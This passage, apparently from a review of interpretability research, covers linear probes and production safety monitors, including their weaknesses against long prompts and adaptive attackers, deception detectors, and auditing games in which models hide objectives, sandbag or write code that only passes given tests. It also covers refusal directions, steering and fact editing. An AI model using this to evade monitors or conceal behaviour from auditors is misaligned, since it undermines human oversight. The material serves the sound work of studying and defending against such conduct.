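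Curved features complicate steering, which usually adds a fixed direction to the activations. On the weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day lies, while a path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered along such curved paths and found that distances along them matched distances between the model's output distributions.

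The space between the days may still be empty. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday ring in equal steps. Steering at layer 28, near the output, changed the model's behaviour fairly smoothly. At layer 2, behaviour barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the ring might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while steering equally far in a direction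 off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Idealised curves can also leave out something a model needs. In the line-breaking task, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained one version of a model on the task itself and another to arrange its counts on an ideal helix. The first version was off by an average of 4.6 characters, and the second by 7.3.

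### Concepts that move with context

The work on circles and curves mostly averages over many prompts to find one point for each day or count. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) instead treats a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which its word appears.

The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five prompts that emphasised particular aspects, such as the feelings a word evokes. They then measured how far and in which direction each word's activations moved. In 23 models, the leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements. The direction of movement varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones.

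But the movements weren't random. They were typically roughly 40 to 50 degrees from the average movement, whereas random directions in a high-dimensional space would be about 90 degrees from it. This helps explain why adding one vector can steer many concepts at once, but none of them exactly. Hu and colleagues call single-vector steering a useful approximation that discards meaningful differences between words. An engineer who finds a direction for "password" in one kind of text may find that it is slightly wrong for another.

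### Reading the wrong layer

A concept can also change form between layers. Feucht and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, processes "six months after August" at the last token position. The number six reaches that position at about layer 15. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could change either the starting month or the number and get the expected answer over 95% of the time. The MLP then combines the two, and immediately after it, their success rate when changing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points.

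The answer doesn't appear reliably on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25. An engineer who probed that circle for February at layer 18 would probably miss it, because the model represents the answer at that layer as the number 14.

A reading can also fail because of the probe. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to weekday activations in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, then used it to change the day in layer 6. On average, the old and new answers scored almost equally. When they instead used a circle from a sparse autoencoder, also fitted at layer 8, the new answer scored much higher than the old one. The weekday was in much the same place in layer 6, but the first probe was too specific to layer 8.

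### Strong signals can hide weak ones

Most methods detect features by finding large variations in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead, and describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two unrelated features. One was easy to compute, as a weighted sum of the inputs was enough, and the other was hard because it needed a complicated nonlinear rule. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both features, but in its last hidden layer the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

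The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. There are also more ways to compute a nonlinear feature than a linear one, and a network that uses several of them spreads the feature over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues say that similar biases occur in transformers.

Suppose "mentions a password" is an easy feature and "helps someone get access they aren't entitled to" is a hard one. A method that ranks features by variance would find the first long before the second, even if the model relied equally on both. A sparse autoencoder has the same bias, because reconstructing large variations reduces its training error more than reconstructing small ones. Experiments that change the activations don't fully correct for this, since researchers usually test features they have already found.

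Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, without ever holding the inputs or the answer in readable form. A toy version for addition uses the numbers 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99. The data's owner hides 7 and 5 by adding the secret keys 61 and 82, which gives 68 and 87. The computer receives only these two numbers and adds them to get 55. The owner then adds the keys to get 43 and subtracts that from 55 to get the answer, 12.

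Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any calculation on encrypted data, so a system doesn't have to represent its concepts in a form that a probe could read. But these schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits push networks towards simpler codes. The example shows why failing to find a concept doesn't prove that it's absent, but it isn't evidence that trained networks encrypt their concepts.

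### The same picture from two networks

Even a complete record of a network's outputs doesn't show how neatly the network is organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so researchers can also display each neuron's behaviour as an image.

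Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to draw the skull using gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the internal representations were very different. The Picbreeder network was close to what the researchers call a unified, factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and little interference between concepts. The trained network's representation was fractured, meaning it split one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning pieces of different concepts affected each other. The researchers compare it to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places.

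If a concept is fractured, a security engineer who finds one mechanism for it can't rule out others. Someone who disabled the arithmetic a network uses for calculus might leave intact the arithmetic it uses for physics. Tests of the output might miss the remaining mechanism until an input activated it.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The network that draws one skull is tiny, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for four kinds of addition, which is evidence against severe fracture. Yet Feucht and colleagues also found that the model couldn't do the equivalent sums when they were written explicitly as arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24, so it fails to apply its general method for adding to a closely related task.

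### Features without human names

A network might also use a distinction that people have no concept for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls these distinctions xeno-representations. It gives the hypothetical example of a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the network might group them by something more precise.

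Part of their argument relies on counting. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide those states into two groups. People could name only a tiny fraction of these divisions, but nearly all of them are arbitrary and useless to a network. The calculation shows that there is plenty of room for unnamed features. It doesn't show that any exist, which Pierucci and colleagues accept is a question for experiments.

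They also argue that current methods would tend to miss such features. Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already named, and they usually judge sparse autoencoder features by how easy they are to label. So it is hard to know whether models mostly use familiar concepts or researchers mostly find the familiar ones. Some of the familiarity is probably real, because training on human text pushes models towards human concepts.

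Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for features that recur across contexts and change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, but that don't get a stable label. A feature could meet these conditions for ordinary reasons. Smith's loop counter, for example, might seem meaningless until somebody worked out the procedure it belonged to. A poorly trained dictionary might also have mixed two familiar concepts into one feature.

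An engineer can still list an unnamed feature by recording where it is, what activates it and what changes when it is removed. A monitor could then raise an alarm whenever the feature was unusually active, but whoever received the alarm could not easily tell whether it was false.

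## Does knowing where a concept is let engineers monitor it?

An engineer who wants to monitor one concept usually trains a linear probe for that concept alone, which doesn't require a catalogue of everything in the model. Google has put probes into its Gemini products and Anthropic has tested them on real traffic, so there is better evidence on monitoring than on most other uses of a model's internals.

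### How a probe reads a scattered concept

To train a linear probe, engineers collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, run them through the model and record the activations. The probe then calculates

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The model itself doesn't change. Once trained, the probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, and it raises an alarm when p passes a chosen threshold.

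A probe's weights define a direction, so it can read a concept spread over thousands of neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and the concept raises each one's activation by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little for any single neuron to be much use. If the neurons otherwise vary independently, adding them up gives a shift of 205 against random variation of √4,096 = 64. That is a shift of 3.2 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway along it gives the right answer about 95% of the time. Real neurons don't vary independently, which can make the total noisier, though training the probe can produce weights that cancel some of the noise.

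A concept may also be encoded in many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations and then trained another probe on what was left. By repeating this, they found 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. A monitor needs only one direction that works well, even if the network itself doesn't use it.

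### Probes on real traffic

Anthropic's monitors check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one language model to check the user's input and another to check the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues added a linear probe that reads every layer of the Claude model it protects.

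Each label used to train this probe covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that harmless openings had little effect. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray token would not set off an alarm.

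Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, which suggests that no single layer held all the useful information. The full probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

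The probe takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The final system uses the probe to screen every exchange, sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month in shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a separate test, people spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts.

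The fairest comparison is with an earlier two-stage system that used only text classifiers. It cost eight times as much to run but refused fewer requests (0.036%). Testers found five serious weaknesses in it in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in the 198,000 attempts on the newer system, so finding one is little evidence that the probe made the system more secure. The probe did clearly reduce the running cost. It may also help because its mistakes overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which supports pairing an internal monitor with one that reads text.

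### Longer and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was prompt length. A probe scores each token, and those scores must be combined into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is +0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a 10,000-token prompt the same request gives an average of −0.99, and the probe misses it. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but a long prompt also contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by chance.

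Both problems appeared in the tests, where the long prompts were mostly computer code and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained all the probes below on shorter prompts:

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New attack variants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
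| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Highest scores only (one version) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 7.61% | 38.52% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The windowed version, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, does this within groups of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't a linear probe. A single direction was enough to read the concept in some prompts, but not enough to monitor it reliably.

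The windowed probe handled long prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the probe missed twice as many of the new attack variants. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the language model only where the probe was uncertain. One combination had a lower overall error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

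Attackers can deliberately evade monitors of this kind, and Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### What activations add to the text

A large language model that reads the text is often a more accurate monitor than a probe that reads another model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and learned from examples written by another model. On six other datasets, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best text classifier caught 55%, but used up to a million times as much compute. Training the probes on a few examples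 from the new setting improved them a lot, and with enough examples they outperformed every language model that the researchers had only prompted.

Probes might still have an advantage if activations contained something about the model's behaviour that the text doesn't show. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using monitors to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the computations that produced the answer. Others read the same model's activations on a copy of the conversation that had been paraphrased, reformatted or given an extra instruction at the start.

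AUC measures a monitor's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Across four models, monitors with the original computations had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The best monitors without them came within 0.014 of that on average. Paraphrasing lowered AUC more, to between 0.87 and 0.91.

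Most of the information these monitors used was therefore available whenever the model processed nearly the same text, not only in the original run. The original run helped more when paraphrasing changed the model's answer. But every monitor in the study used the same model's activations, so the result doesn't show that an outside classifier reading only text would do as well.

### Most alarms can be false

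Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The windowed probe in the Gemini tests caught about 91% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless short prompts. On the same million requests, those rates would give 91 true alarms and about 7,000 false ones, so about 1% of alarms would be real. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the same share of short attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so about 3% of its alarms would be real.

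A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another monitor examines the 1,090 flagged requests from the first example, confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. If the two monitors' mistakes are independent, 81 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 89% are real. The second monitor also rejects 9 real alarms, so the service now misses 19 harmful requests instead of 10. Both companies use a second check to reduce false alarms, pairing a probe that needs little compute with a classifier that needs more.

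Most flags can be wrong even when the flag rate is low. At a rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's system would flag 500 requests in a million. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those flags would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how flagged requests are handled, since refusing a harmless request affects a user directly, while checking it a second time only takes more computing time.

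### Learning something that resembles the concept

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If every harmful example is also rude, the probe may detect rudeness rather than harm. Using more neurons or layers won't fix this, because the problem is in the examples.

Deception is especially prone to this problem. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations such as concealing insider trading. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated text. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, found that these probes often raised false alarms on text that was false or sounded deceptive but wasn't meant to mislead anyone. In these tests, the model was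 being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's lie.

Detectors can also miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared lies that a model was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but for spontaneous lies the AUC was 0.53 to 0.72. One explanation is that the detector had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test answers were spontaneous lies, so an overall score would hide most of this failure.

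"Deception" may be too broad a concept for one probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUC by 0.032 with a single general probe. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and build a probe for each. Even then, a probe fitted to one layer may not work at another if the model represents the concept differently there.

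Strategic deception, where a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal, is the most worrying kind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on it. Detectors trained on simpler lies might work on it too, but an engineer would need evidence of this before pausing a model's release because of an alarm, particularly if the model had done nothing visibly wrong.

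### Detecting a concept doesn't predict behaviour

A monitor detects whether a concept is present in the current input. Engineers often want to know other things, such as how the model would behave on a different input.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps with that. In one example, a short program defines a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

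Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments. They then gave a strong language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations or answered questions about them in ordinary English. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models.

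The tools detected relevant concepts but rarely showed how the network used them. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. The study allowed predictors only to read, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

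### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group, the auditors, tries to discover it. Unlike an engineer training a probe, the auditors don't know what they are looking for.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, a model secretly tried to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams investigating the model found this objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. The experiment therefore shows little about how much examining the model's internals helps on its own.

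Anthropic later ran a similar game in which the auditor had no access to the training data and used a natural language autoencoder, a tool introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with this tool usually failed to find the hidden motivation, but succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

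The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes quoting phrases that don't appear in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation.

In the broadest comparison so far, methods that don't examine a model's internals did best. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

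Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

Part of the problem was how the auditor used the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. A better auditor might have followed this up, so these results don't measure everything the tools could reveal.

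Tools that examine a model's internals should be most useful when its written output doesn't reveal what it is hiding. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits without internal access succeeded more often when models mentioned their hidden bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteur models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

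*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability, and two of the five models tested did this by imitating a weaker model. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Deception probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but the probes also gave false alarms on harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the improvement was hard to interpret. One team and five models are too few to estimate error rates reliably.

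Outside auditors often can't use internal tools, because they generally have only black-box access before a model's release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Even auditors with full access may find real models harder to audit than these test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow task changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops more diffusely during ordinary training.

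## Does knowing where a concept is let engineers change or remove it?

Correcting a false fact, suppressing a habit or deleting dangerous knowledge is harder than monitoring, which only requires reading a concept. The change has to affect something the network uses, leave everything else alone, and last. The obvious plan is to find where the network stores the concept and make the change there. Researchers first tested this plan thoroughly on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

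### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs were:

1. In the clean run, the model received the normal prompt and predicted "Seattle". The researchers saved all its activations.
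2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so the model usually got the answer wrong.
3. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one layer and one token position. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector carried information the model could use to recall the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions there brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

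They then tried to rewrite facts in those layers. An MLP's last weight matrix, W, turns the activations of its neurons, k, into the vector Wk that it adds to the residual stream. If k stands for the Space Needle and Wk leads to "Seattle", an editor can look for another vector, y, that leads to "Paris", and change W so that it produces y instead. The simplest such change is

W′ = W + (y − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

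Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (y − Wk), which is y. The change also affects other subjects whose activations overlap with k. If another subject's activations have the same length as k and a cosine of 0.1 with it, the MLP's output for that subject changes by a tenth as much. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, adjusts the formula to minimise the edit's effect on patterns common in ordinary text.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method, ROME, by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just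 as reliably, but the true answer for similar subjects was then more probable only 40.4% of the time.

The edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks, which need a second edit. But on average, ROME worked best at roughly the layers and token positions that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stores facts.

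### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection for each fact separately. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they traced how much of the lost probability came back when they restored a group of five neighbouring layers. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit as

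(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5.

Edits generally did not score higher at layers with strong tracing effects, which suggests that the place where a model stores a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. The correlation between tracing effects and edit scores was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

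ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain but also shows that an edit can work at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task of little practical use that they had designed to resemble tracing.

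They suggest that because the residual stream gathers information over many layers, an edit to one layer can override what several others have contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where information flows when the model runs normally, which may not be where a change would have the most effect.

Later research also separates the two questions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a model produce a probe's reading of a concept and which produce the next token. Ablating the parts that contributed only to the token changed the token in at least 92% of cases and left the reading almost the same. Ablating the parts that contributed only to the reading lowered the reading for most concepts. In a pilot reported in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), ablating a concept's direction at the layer where the concept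 was clearest suppressed behaviour no more than a matched control did. Editing methods developed from ROME still rely on causal tracing, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is worrying for security because it implies that an edit can override a fact without erasing it. Testing the model only on the original question won't show whether the fact was erased or just overridden.

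### Removing or adding a direction

Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. Let h be the activations of a layer and v a direction of length one. The product h·v measures how strongly the feature is present, so ablating the direction means subtracting that amount of v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The reading along v is now zero. Steering instead adds a fixed multiple of v to the activations: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activations away from the concept.

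Either change can affect other concepts. Suppose another feature has direction u, also of length one, and the cosine between u and v is c. If only this feature is active, with strength s, then h = su and the reading along v is sc. Ablation subtracts scv from h, which lowers the reading along u by sc². The feature therefore loses a fraction c² of its strength, or 9% when c = 0.3.

Steering shifts the reading along u by αc, regardless of how strong the other feature was. With α = 10 and c = 0.3, the shift is 3. Ablation would reduce a feature of strength 5 by only 0.45, whereas steering would increase it by 3. Steering would also make an absent feature appear with a strength of 3. The difference is proportionally larger for small overlaps. At c = 0.01, ablation removes 0.01% of the other feature, while the same steering still shifts its reading by 0.1. A layer may contain thousands of features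 with overlaps of that size.

The calculation assumes that the engineer has the right direction and that the concept needs only one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models of the time depended heavily on one direction. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found structure with up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

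A common way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations for texts that show the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Chen and colleagues used such differences in 2025 to make "persona vectors", which represent character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and extracts the activations automatically. Engineers can use the vector to monitor a trait, and subtracting it can suppress the trait, which is useful when fine-tuning has introduced one by accident. Other researchers combined ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. When an engineer adds several vectors at once, the overlap calculation applies to every pair, so controlling one trait may also shift another.

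Steering can be precise. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote a false value into the activations at a single token, and the model used that value in the next step of its calculation. The researchers knew in advance what the model was tracking and what it would do next, but engineers rarely know this about a concept such as deception.

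### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated request.

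A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by filling an answer with bridges and ignoring the question. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts:

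| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. Among the methods that change activations, it came closest to matching the performance of fine-tuning.

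The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept raises the first of two neurons by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but both neurons share the same random noise. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along that direction also lowers the second neuron, which the concept never does. The difference in means gives (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes.

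Better detection didn't improve the sparse autoencoder's steering either. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917 but its steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled features their own way, autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. LoRA scored lowest of the three fine-tuning methods, so prompting still had a clear lead.

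A security engineer can't simply use prompts instead, because an attacker can write prompts too. Other text in the model's input can counteract an instruction, while a change to the activations is made outside the text. AxBench also measured only how well methods add a concept to an answer. Engineers more often want to keep a concept out, and a method that does this well could still score badly on AxBench.

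Increasing the steering strength also made the model follow its instructions less well in every method that Wu and colleagues tested. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a model pushed off topic sometimes corrected itself partway through its answer, while the steering was still on. This effect was strongest in the largest model tested.

### Repairing insecure code

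Language models often write code with well-known security flaws. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that the same model can often name the flaw, explain why it's dangerous and write the fix when asked directly. In the models studied, the early layers registered the risky pattern, but this signal had no effect in the middle of the network. At the last layer, the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code outweighed it.

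The team built a steering vector for each type of flaw and added it where the signal was being outweighed. In the best result, this reduced insecure code by 74%, which would take a model from 40 insecure programs in every 100 to about 10. The method needed almost no extra computation, and Sandoval says that general code quality did not fall.

Other researchers agree that these models contain more information about security than they use. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also detected insecure code early in the network, although the model still wrote it. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that successful methods mainly help a model use the information it already has at the right point in the code.

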